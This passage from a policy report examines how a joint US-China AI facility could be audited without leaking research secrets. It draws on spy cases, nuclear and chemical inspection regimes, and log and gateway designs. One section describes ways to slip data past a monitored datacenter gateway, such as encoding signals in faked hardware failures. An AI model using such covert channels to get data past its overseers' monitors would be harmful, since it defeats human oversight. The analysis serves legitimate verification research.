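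At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her question, two researchers write an answer, and a security officer reviews it. The answer then goes to her building on a storage device, which staff wipe afterwards. Two people must be present for the transfer.

Any follow-up question would have to take the same route. The researchers who answer have to guess what matters for work they are not allowed to see. Chen cannot notice a flaw in the recipe or a danger that arises only when somebody combines it with her data. AI research often advances by combining ideas from different areas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the strictest separation is particularly hard to reconcile with this.

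Splitting staff into compartments can greatly limit what a rival learns. If 100 people at Dean's rate of 0.5 per cent are split into four compartments of 25, the chance that a rival has at least one spy among them stays at 39 per cent. But the chance of a spy in every compartment is only about 1 in 5,000, so the rival will almost certainly miss some of the secrets. Compartments therefore protect a long recipe whose parts are useless separately. They do much less to protect a compact idea like the transformer, because it would fit inside one compartment.

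The experts largely agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments and that insiders are a primary risk. But participants from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Rules that would slow research or damage an organisation's culture were highly controversial. Hardly anyone denied that such rules did harm or that strong security required them, so the argument was about whether protecting the secrets justified the harm. It may not for a company that depends on a market lead of a few months, but two governments trying to prevent a covert project would probably accept more disruption.

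### Auditors go home too

RAND's rules are designed for a facility where everyone works for the same side. Level 5 restricts the chosen insights to staff cleared by one country and excludes routine sharing with foreign governments. A facility with both American and Chinese auditors would break that rule even if no researcher ever left.

Researchers who tell a foreign government about a training method usually commit a crime, but auditors are employed to report to their own government. When auditors return home, officials could ask them about the method as well as the compliance findings. A treaty could forbid such questions, but nobody could check what was said in a private debriefing. Restricting what each auditor sees is also a poor defence, because an auditor looking for a hidden training run has to see the whole site. An auditor must also understand the methods to judge a safety case,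 and will usually remember them afterwards.

The two governments could choose how long auditors stay. Suppose a site has 20 auditor posts on each side and replaces people one at a time at regular intervals.

| Arrangement | Departures from each side | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month rotation | One every nine days; 400 people in ten years | Governments hear fresh first-hand accounts, and hosts have little time to win auditors over | Almost every new insight gets home within days, and auditors barely learn how the site works |
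| Five-year postings | One every three months; 40 people in ten years | Auditors know the site well enough to notice something odd | Hosts have years to befriend, bribe or blackmail them |
| No exit | None while the secrets matter | Insights can leave only through reports or spies | Governments must trust people they cannot question, and few experts would volunteer |

Long postings would not delay leaks by much. An auditor who leaves after five years still knows last week's discovery, and someone leaves at least every three months, so an insight known to all the auditors could get out within three months. A waiting period would help more. If auditors spent their final year on work that needs no access to new research, such as counting chips, they would go home knowing no method less than a year old. At the historical rate of progress, the newest methods would by then be about three times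 as efficient as the ones they knew.

This compromise is probably the best available, but it fails if auditors can write home freely. An encrypted letter to Beijing or Washington can contain a training recipe as easily as a complaint about a locked door. Auditors still need a quick way to raise an alarm, so during the posting their private messages would have to be very short or follow a fixed form. Both governments might find that hard to accept, since each would have officials abroad who could explain little of what they had seen. The same limit would have to apply to holidays, because an auditor who flies home could tell everything in an afternoon.

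### Los Alamos and its spies

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, is the closest historical match to filtered transparency. Scientists lived there with their families behind a guarded fence. Censors read their mail, and the army restricted their travel, but residents could visit Santa Fe. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, let the scientists discuss the whole design at regular meetings. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would have preferred each scientist to know only what their own work required.

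The rules did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from giving a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in Santa Fe in June 1945. Another physicist, Ted Hall, had offered to help the Soviets in New York the year before. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material in all. Two of them each supplied the bomb design, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in August 1949. The second copy reassured Soviet scientists that American agents had not planted the first. In a joint facility, a returning auditor could confirm a spy's information in the same way.

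Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are uncertain. The historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies a gain of two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, points out that Soviet scientists spent so long checking the stolen data that it may have saved them no time, though it did greatly reduce their uncertainty.

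The theft also weakened a control on materials. Britain and the United States had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The poor ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough to make plutonium, but a plutonium bomb required the difficult design that the spies supplied. The plan for AI similarly relies on controlling chips, and stolen insights would let a covert project do more with the few chips it had hidden.

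Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, who had been a Communist activist in Germany. But the project badly needed physicists, many of the best sympathised with the Soviet Union, and the job of finding spies was split between the FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other. Groves later said that his security system had concentrated on preventing careless leaks rather than finding disloyal staff. Stricter compartments would have limited what Fuchs and Hall knew, but a determined intelligence service can recruit in more than one compartment, and the Soviets also had sources on the Oak Ridge uranium plant and at a Canadian reactor site.

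Most of these spies acted from conviction, and several had help from relatives. Money was a weaker motive, perhaps because the penalties included long imprisonment and death. Motives could differ in AI. The study suggests that they could include nationalism and a belief in open-source software, and that money would matter more while research stays in private companies.

### Closed cities and exit permits

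The Soviet Union went further in its own nuclear programme, building about ten closed cities that were fenced off and left off public maps. Residents had better food, housing and pay than most Soviet citizens, but they needed passes to come and go, and relatives needed permission to visit. In the early years of the city now called Ozyorsk, which made plutonium, residents could leave only in exceptional cases.

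No Western spy comparable to Fuchs is publicly known to have worked in these cities. This is some evidence that sealing a site works, though the West already had bombs and so had less need of Soviet designs. The secrecy also hid accidents. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Ozyorsk plant and contaminated a large area, and the Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989. A sealed AI site could hide a dangerous failure just as well, which would defeat much of the purpose of having auditors there.

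China now applies exit controls to AI staff who live in ordinary cities. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In September it reported that the government had extended the rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Nuclear scientists, managers of state companies and important university researchers already faced such limits, which sometimes affected their families too (吳賜山, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). The measures are not a general travel ban, and according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃馨慧, 2026), it is unclear whether they cover the families of all restricted staff. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, so the details may be wrong.

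Since 15 September, a published regulation has also allowed China to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in ways that may threaten the country's industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among residents and foreign businesses. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

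Exit permits do little to stop a researcher from meeting a foreign agent in Beijing, but they are better at preventing emigration and the resulting loss of skills that nobody can write down. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) links China's tighter exit restrictions to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. It also cites Bloomberg's warning that ambitious specialists may now feel they have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. If the most mobile people leave before they become important enough to restrict, the policy could drive away some of the talent it is meant to keep.

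Such controls would also affect auditors. A Chinese auditor whose family needs the state's permission to travel could hardly refuse to answer the state's questions back in China, regardless of the treaty's terms.

### Rights and recruitment

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit that right by law where national security requires it. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. A narrow travel restriction on a few hundred volunteers, with a fixed end date and a right of appeal, would be much easier to defend than a vague power to restrict travel across a whole industry. Restricting family members' travel is harder to justify because they never agreed to the job.

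In a democracy, the facility would depend mainly on staff consenting to the restrictions. It could offer high pay and good housing in return for limits on travel, much as remote military bases do. But few people can do the work. A note to *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If 30 of them refused the restrictions, the project would lose more than a fifth of that group.

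Clearance rules would exclude more people, because many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals and level 5 would keep them away from the most sensitive insights. Rejecting people on weak evidence can also backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven claims that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

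### Whistleblowers

Staff who see their employer break the agreement are among the best sources an auditor could have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 onwards, but some of the stricter rules would discourage people from using it. At level 4, for example, a security team looks for unusual behaviour by comparing records of building entries, travel, meetings and the content of messages, so it would immediately notice an engineer who suddenly spent an hour with a Chinese auditor.

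California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to officials or appropriate colleagues, but it was not written to cover reports to a rival government. If an American employee told a Chinese auditor about an illegal training run at an American company, prosecutors might treat the report as espionage, even though the agreement depends on such information. The treaty and both countries' laws would have to make these reports legal, and the facility would have to exempt conversations with auditors from its monitoring.

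That exemption would also give a spy a private meeting with a foreign official. To prevent this, an auditor from each country could attend. Neither could then receive a secret without the other knowing, though a frightened employee might not want an official from their own country in the room. Letting employees send anonymous written reports to both teams at once would partly solve this.

Employers can also use secrecy rules to punish critics. When OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, he said that a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was part of the reason. An outside body would need to review dismissals like this, because otherwise a company could silence its staff by calling any complaint a leak.

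### When someone resigns

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, resigned from Los Alamos for reasons of conscience at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb. Security officers confronted him with a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, and they let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. As far as anyone knows, he leaked no secrets, but the condition kept his colleagues from hearing reasons that some of them might have shared.

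A modern facility could let people leave with less suspicion by using cooling-off periods. The RAND study proposes these for staff who move between the most secret compartments, and they would also suit people who quit. The facility could move a departing researcher to unclassified work for a year on full pay, while the secrets the researcher knows lose value. Without such an arrangement, a researcher in California could join a competitor the next day, since the state does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for rivals. A secrecy agreement would still apply, but a former employer can rarely tell whether the researcher's new colleagues learned a method from the researcher or invented it independently.

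Some proposals would track people for much longer. *Article IX* would let an international agency interview researchers who once worked on restricted AI topics and monitor where they live and who employs them. This monitoring is meant to support a ban on certain research, but it could also show that several former staff of a joint facility had moved to the same unexplained address, which might be the first sign of a covert project. It would be intrusive, and a state running a covert project could hide its recruits by giving them false jobs.

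Governments can also fund civilian research jobs for former staff, so that they have less reason to sell their skills. The United States and other countries did this for former weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed, through a centre in Moscow. An AI facility would have few former staff, and they would probably be easy to employ, so a similar programme should cost very little compared with the facility itself. It would not stop people who leak out of conviction, as Fuchs and Hall did.

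## How have inspectors checked secret sites without learning the secrets?

One way to protect a secret from auditors is to arrange the inspection so that they never see it. Arms inspectors have worked like this for decades, because the states that admit them have warhead designs, military bases and industrial processes to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state that opens up enough to prove its compliance may become less secure. To limit what they learn, inspectors have let the host cover sensitive items, examined the secret only through an instrument, or watched only the exits. Some have instead been stationed alongside the staff, which protects secrets least.

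### What a host may cover, and what it then owes

Under managed access, the host may shield unrelated secrets but must still answer the question of whether it is complying with the treaty. Two treaty texts define managed access in detail. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees. The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which any member state can request at any site in another member state, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The other is the Additional Protocol, a supplement that states may add to their inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The table compares the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* with those in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA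 Safeguards* (2026).

| | Challenge inspection | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Normally 24 hours; two hours or less at a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff, none from the accusing or the accused state | IAEA staff; the host may reject individuals |
| What the host may protect | Anything sensitive that has nothing to do with chemical weapons | Information useful for making nuclear weapons, commercial secrets, safety and physical security |
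| What it owes in return | "Every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it hid is innocent | Enough access for "credible assurance" that nothing nuclear is undeclared |
| Who sets the limits | Host and inspectors negotiate on the spot | Host and IAEA agree arrangements |

The Convention lists measures a host may take to protect its secrets. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the factory's process from the result. It may have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. To show that a covered object does not violate the Convention, the host might lift part of the cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway.

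The host decides how much of a cover to lift, and inspectors cannot remove it themselves. But their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so a host that hides too much will look guilty. The host may also ask for confidential details to be removed from the draft report, and the OPCW's staff decide whether to agree. AI companies that hosted assessments in 2026 had more power than these hosts, because they could usually insist on a redaction.

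If the two sides still disagree about the boundary of the site after 72 hours of talks there, the host's version stands, but it must contain the whole area that the accusing state named. The host can therefore delay the inspection but cannot exclude the suspicious building.

Chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after they reach the country before they get inside a site. Meanwhile they can film the exits and check departing vehicles, but they cannot inspect people who are leaving or their private cars. That exemption makes sense for chemical weapons, since a production line is too large to carry out by hand. The delay would be far too long for an AI facility, where an engineer could erase the record of a training run in seconds. An engineer could also leave with a terabyte of weights on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Auditors at an AI site would need to be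 there already, and the site would have to search everyone who left.

Covering things up also hides less of the evidence in a chemical plant than in a datacenter. Inspectors mostly don't need to see a plant's computer screens to tell whether it makes nerve agent, but nearly all of a datacenter's evidence is on its computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspections of AI developers could include interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. Most of these methods would fail if the host could log off its computers first.

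The rule on samples transfers better, since the code reviews that Scher describes would also report only whether something forbidden is present. But they would need a list of forbidden methods as exact as the Convention's lists of chemicals. Random selection is also useful. If one of 20 buildings hides something and inspectors choose five, they have a 25 per cent chance of picking it. A factory can't move its production line to another building overnight, but an operator can move a training run to other servers within minutes. Auditors would therefore have to freeze the records of all the servers before choosing which to check.

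### Residue at Parchin

Nuclear inspectors have another advantage because nuclear work leaves traces. The Additional Protocol lets them wipe surfaces and collect soil, and a laboratory can identify a single particle of uranium. If a state cannot admit them to certain places, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in other ways, such as letting them sample nearby.

Iran tested this approach at Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past experiments relevant to nuclear weapons. From 2012 Iran refused access to the suspect building, while satellite photographs showed earthmoving and alterations. In 2015 it agreed to a compromise in which Iranian technicians took the samples themselves under the IAEA's supervision. Critics called this self-inspection. The laboratories found two particles of processed uranium, too few to settle what had happened. The IAEA reported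 that Iran's alterations had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify the site.

Once an operator has overwritten a disk, a deleted file leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors look for. Electricity bills and wear on chips may show that somebody ran a large computation, but not what it computed. An AI agreement would therefore depend much more than a nuclear one on records that inspectors secured before any dispute began.

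### Exemptions, spying and a right that nobody uses

When the United States accepted the Additional Protocol, it kept "sole discretion" to exclude activities of direct national security significance, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis that Secretary of State Colin Powell sent to the president. The exclusion did little harm because the United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons and joined mainly to persuade other countries to join. In a US-China agreement on AI, the same clause would let each government exempt the research that the other wanted to check.

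Hosts have reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Iraq had long claimed that the inspectors were spies, partly as an excuse for obstructing them, and the reports made that excuse more believable. Challenge inspections reduce this risk by keeping citizens of the accusing state off the team. That state may send an observer, who may contact its embassy throughout the inspection, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. Filtered transparency reverses this principle because the auditors come from the rival government.

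No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports none from 1997 to July 2025, and Scher describes the right as unused in 2026. The OPCW keeps inspectors trained for one, but 51 member states had not told it where a team should enter the country, and 107 had provided no record of which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

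The reasons are mostly political. A state that requests an inspection has to accuse another in front of all the members, may expose the source of its information, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may retaliate with its own request. Governments have preferred milder steps, such as asking the OPCW for technical help after an attack on their own territory. In March 2026 five European states sent a formal request for clarification, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

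The OPCW's director-general told member states in OPCW (2025) that the Convention does not let the organisation's own staff start an investigation. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by giving auditors a routine right to check any part of a site, so that nobody has to make an accusation first.

### Sites that the host never declared

Managed access helps only if inspectors go to the right place. The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites every year but almost entirely missed a large covert weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The Congressional Research Service (2017) traces the Additional Protocol's wider powers to that failure.

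In a more recent case, Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under Bashar al-Assad and declared 27 chemical weapons production facilities. Inspectors verified that all of them were destroyed. But according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a team sent in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the organisation now suspects more than 100 others.

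Inspectors had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven, but they could not find the weapons until a new government came to power. UN News (2026) credits the new government's cooperation for the breakthrough. Even then, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after the authorities had reported the location.

For 12 years, inspectors in Syria could therefore tell that something was wrong but could not prove it. A state with a covert AI project would have less to hide than Syria had, because a modest cluster of chips looks much like any other computer room. Even strict rules inside a declared research datacenter do not cover undeclared ones.

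### Instruments that show only pass or fail

A country cannot cover up a warhead that inspectors have come to check. In July 1989 American scientists held a radiation detector over a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. The gamma rays confirmed that the warhead contained plutonium and uranium, but the detailed spectrum also contained clues to its design. The Soviet Union had agreed to this one demonstration, but neither country would have allowed such measurements routinely.

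An information barrier puts a sealed instrument between the inspector and the data. The instrument measures the object, compares the result with limits both sides have agreed on, and turns on a green or red light. One common test is whether the plutonium contains less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 for every ten parts of plutonium-239, as weapon material usually does. Inspectors learn whether the object passed, but not its exact composition.

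At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a system that checked six properties of a real weapon component, including the mass, age and symmetry of its plutonium. The system's lights worked as planned. But the United States, Russia and the IAEA never put such a system into regular use, and their joint programme ended two years later.

Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. In their main exercise, held in Norway in 2009, they swapped their real positions, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a weapon and Britons playing the inspectors. The "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so no real secret was at risk. The inspectors used seals, photographs and a jointly designed information barrier to track the object through dismantling, while the hosts escorted them and covered sensitive items. A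 second exercise followed in Britain in 2010.

The exercises showed that two countries could build such an instrument together and agree on rules for a visit. They also showed that seals can prove an object is the same one the host presented on the first day, but not that it was a real weapon then.

Both sides also have to trust the instrument. The host worries that it secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to turn green. One remedy is to build many identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one copy in ten, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of using a rigged one. If the host has rigged them all, the inspectors will find the fault in any copy they take apart, provided they can recognise it.

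To make faults easier to recognise, researchers at Princeton built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for an expert to check under a microscope, and its designers could not have planned to deceive a future warhead inspector. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. An instrument that reruns AI computations would need chips far too complicated for either government to examine this way.

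Information barriers also rely on physics in a way that AI inspection cannot, because a host cannot change the gamma rays that plutonium emits. An instrument that reads a datacenter's logs measures only what the host's computers wrote, so a pass is weak evidence unless something independent of the host confirms that the logs are accurate.

### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid storing the secret measurement. Their 2014 design uses ideas from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. The inspector has a reference warhead, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile, and wants to know whether a second object is identical.

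The host fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. A plain reading would produce a kind of X-ray picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector in advance with the count that it expects to be missing. If a genuine warhead should let through m neutrons to a certain detector, and both sides have agreed on a total of N, then

preloaded count + measured count = (N − m) + m = N

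Every detector behind a genuine warhead therefore ends at about N, and the picture is blank. Suppose N is 5,000 and m is 3,000, so the host preloads 2,000. A fake that lets through only 2,700 neutrons gives a total of 4,700. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about √5,000, or 71, so a shortfall of 300 is very unlikely to be chance. The host also has to make the preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way as the neutron counts, or the amount of variation would reveal m.

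A dishonest host might preload one set of detectors to suit a fake. The inspector therefore decides at the last moment which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. A doctored set will be behind the wrong object half the time, and both readings will then look wrong. After five rounds, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton and Yale tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. Comparing the bubble counts showed whether two arrangements matched. Two years later a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a design that uses high-energy light to identify particular isotopes. The light passes through the object and then through a metal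 foil that scrambles the signal. Only the host knows the foil's composition. The team could tell a stand-in containing uranium from a hoax containing lead.

Both experiments used simple objects, and nobody has publicly tried either method on a real warhead. A failed test can also reveal part of the design, because the differences no longer cancel out. An honest host could therefore give away a secret if it positions a warhead slightly wrongly.

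A cryptographic hash can already show whether two AI model files are identical without revealing their contents. But this kind of comparison is less useful for AI research than for warheads, because warheads of one type stay the same for decades and researchers change their models every day. The main question at a research datacenter is whether a new model is safe and lawful, and there is no approved original to compare it with.

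### Counting missiles at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, used a simpler method that gave inspectors no right to enter the secret building. Up to 30 Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the same number of Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Both groups watched the gates around the clock and patrolled the fence.

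The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from outside. The plant had to send every vehicle large enough to hold a missile through one gate, where inspectors could measure it. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. Anything too small to contain an SS-20, which was about 16 metres long, could leave unchecked, so most of the plant's work stayed private.

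The arrangement led to one serious dispute, over an X-ray scanner called CargoScan. The Americans wanted to use it on the sealed canisters, but Soviet officials objected that the procedures had not been settled and that the scanner might reveal too much about the SS-25. In March 1990 the plant sent out several missiles without a scan, over the inspectors' protests. Negotiators settled the procedures within weeks, and the inspectors began using the scanner.

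Gate monitoring under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years, and a later treaty kept Americans at Votkinsk until 2009. By then Russia had no inspectors at an American factory and resented the imbalance. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The missile came from a different manufacturer, which the monitoring at Votkinsk did not cover, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

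The method worked because a missile is huge, has to leave by road or rail, and cannot be in two places at once. Nuclear inspectors rely on similar facts when they balance a plant's accounts. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If the inspectors find only 88, they ask where the other two went. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not detect the theft.

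Like the size limit at Votkinsk, a cap on outgoing data stops large things but lets small ones through. It helps prevent someone from stealing weights over a network, but not from carrying them out on a memory card or leaving with insights, which have no size a guard could measure.

### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, normally at least two per site. Scher cites this as a precedent for placing auditors in AI organisations. The plant's owner must give inspectors offices and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and they normally leave a site after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

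Inspectors stationed permanently at a plant see it on ordinary days, not only when it has prepared for a visit. They can attend the morning meeting, notice that a repair keeps being postponed, and compare what managers report with what operators tell them.

Having inspectors on site does not guarantee that they will recognise a danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant and knew about acid leaks there, but its staff had not grasped how serious they were. The agency had also let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks, and its inspector general later concluded that the owner's finances had strongly influenced that decision.

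The NRC's model would suit an AI facility in most respects. Auditors who worked there every day would be hard to mislead with a prepared tour, and they could secure records before a dispute began. But they would need rare skills, and limits on their tenure would make those skills harder to keep. The OPCW, which also limits its inspectors to seven years, says this makes expertise hard to retain. In 2024 its member states let it rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably helped.

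The NRC also never had to deal with secrecy between rivals, because its inspectors work for the same country as the plant. They may read everything, and the law relies on them to keep it confidential. The inspectors at Votkinsk did come from a rival state, but they stayed outside the fence. IAEA inspectors do enter foreign nuclear plants, and the NPT Briefing Book shows that the host must protect their free communication with headquarters, but they answer to an international agency and mostly measure material. No inspection regime has yet given a rival's officials both an employee's access to secret research and free communication with their own government.

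## How can auditors verify an AI facility's releases without full access?

Auditors who see everything an employee sees will leave knowing many of the facility's algorithmic insights, but much of their work requires less access. An auditor can find out whether a guard let out the wrong disk, or whether a reviewer cut an embarrassing paragraph for no good reason, while knowing very little about how the models work. Finding out whether a team ran a forbidden experiment is much harder with limited access.

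| Question | What auditors must see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did only permitted things leave? | A complete record of what crossed the boundary, the list of approvals, and the contents of any report they pick | Everything that stays inside, and the weights themselves, since a hash identifies the file |
| Did the redactions hide only what they should? | The full report, the cut version and the reason for each cut | Code, data and experiments that the report does not discuss |
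| Does the research inside keep the rules? | What the computers ran, or reliable answers about it | Possibly the code and data, if programs do the reading |

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check AI developers: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. A restricted facility would probably need some of each.

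### Recording everything that leaves

Auditors need a complete log to check releases. For reports and disks, the log can be simple. A clerk from each government records every item's hash, size, destination and approval, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody deletes or changes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Both governments keep the latest hash, so neither can rewrite the log undetected.

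Network traffic moves too fast for clerks to inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway for a datacenter whose operator and auditors distrust each other's electronics. All traffic entering or leaving the site passes through the gateway. As in MIRI's system for checking model outputs, the auditors receive only hashes and later choose which of the matching data a sealed facility will check. To block hidden signals, the gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender could choose freely, such as connection numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through small delays.

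The replacement values must be random, and neither side should control them, so each side's machine commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The operator also needs to know that the gateway sends the auditors only hashes. It can check this with a passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre and gives the operator an exact copy of what the auditors receive.

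Nobody has built the gateway, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Some hidden signals would still get through. For instance, an operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this method could leak about 1,000 bits a day from an inference datacenter with 200,000 chips. That is far too slow for stealing weights, but a thief could send a 256-bit encryption key in about six hours. A research datacenter that sends out only reports and finished weights would have far fewer connections to abuse.

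The gateway's main weakness is that it covers only the cables that run through it. A radio signal or a memory card in someone's shoe would bypass it. MIRI's design for such a system therefore adds physical monitoring.

### Checking a sample of the log

Suppose a facility logs 10,000 releases, of which 20 are improper. If an auditor checks 500 at random, each improper release has a 95 per cent chance of escaping the check. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the auditor finds at least one with a probability of about 64 per cent. In general, if the auditor checks n of N releases and m are improper, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

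P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

| Releases checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 20 | The same, if the auditor recognises only half of the improper releases checked | Largest number of improper releases that a clean sample cannot rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64% | 40% | 58 |
| 1,500 | 96% | 79% | 18 |

Tripling the sample helps a great deal against someone who breaks the rules 20 times, but a sample of 1,500 has only a 15 per cent chance of catching someone who breaks them once. A single page can reveal a valuable insight, so auditors should read every report that contains free text and sample only items that could hold little information, such as rounded scores. They could probably read more than that, since 10,000 releases at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, less than two years' work for one person. Sampling is more useful at inference datacenters, which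 may send out millions of answers a day.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even partial checks can deter a government that wants its cheating to stay secret. Such a government should hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the damage from getting caught exceeds what it expects to gain. This works well for small, repeated violations but less well for a theft of weights, because one success might be worth almost any diplomatic embarrassment.

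These percentages apply only to releases in the log. Suppose an engineer carries 20 improper files out on a memory card and nobody records them. The log then contains only the 10,000 proper releases, and an auditor who reads every entry will find nothing wrong.

Auditors need evidence from outside the log to find missing entries. They could compare the log with the gateway's hashes, the guards' search records and the inference datacenters' delivery records. They could also have volunteers try to carry harmless test files past the guards. If the guards miss 6 of 50, about 12 per cent of similar attempts probably succeed, although a professional smuggler would succeed more often than a volunteer.

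### Fixing the full report before anyone cuts it

To judge redactions later, auditors need to be sure that the "original" they are shown is the one that existed before the cuts. A cryptographic commitment provides this. Before redaction begins, the auditors compute

c = H(r, m)

where m is the full report, r is a long random number and H is a hash function. They publish c and keep m and r inside. Years later, anyone who receives m and r can recompute c and confirm that nobody has changed a word.

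The random number r prevents readers from guessing what was left out. Suppose the published version omits only a test score between 0 and 1,000. If the hash didn't include r, a reader could try each possible score, compute 1,001 hashes and see which one matches c.

Committing to each passage separately is better. If a report has 40 passages, the auditors hash each one with its own random number, then hash the 40 results together to get c. The public version gives the text and random number of every published passage, but only the hash of each passage that reviewers cut. Readers can then verify that the published passages belong to the original report and count the missing ones. An appeal panel could later release one of the cut passages without revealing the others.

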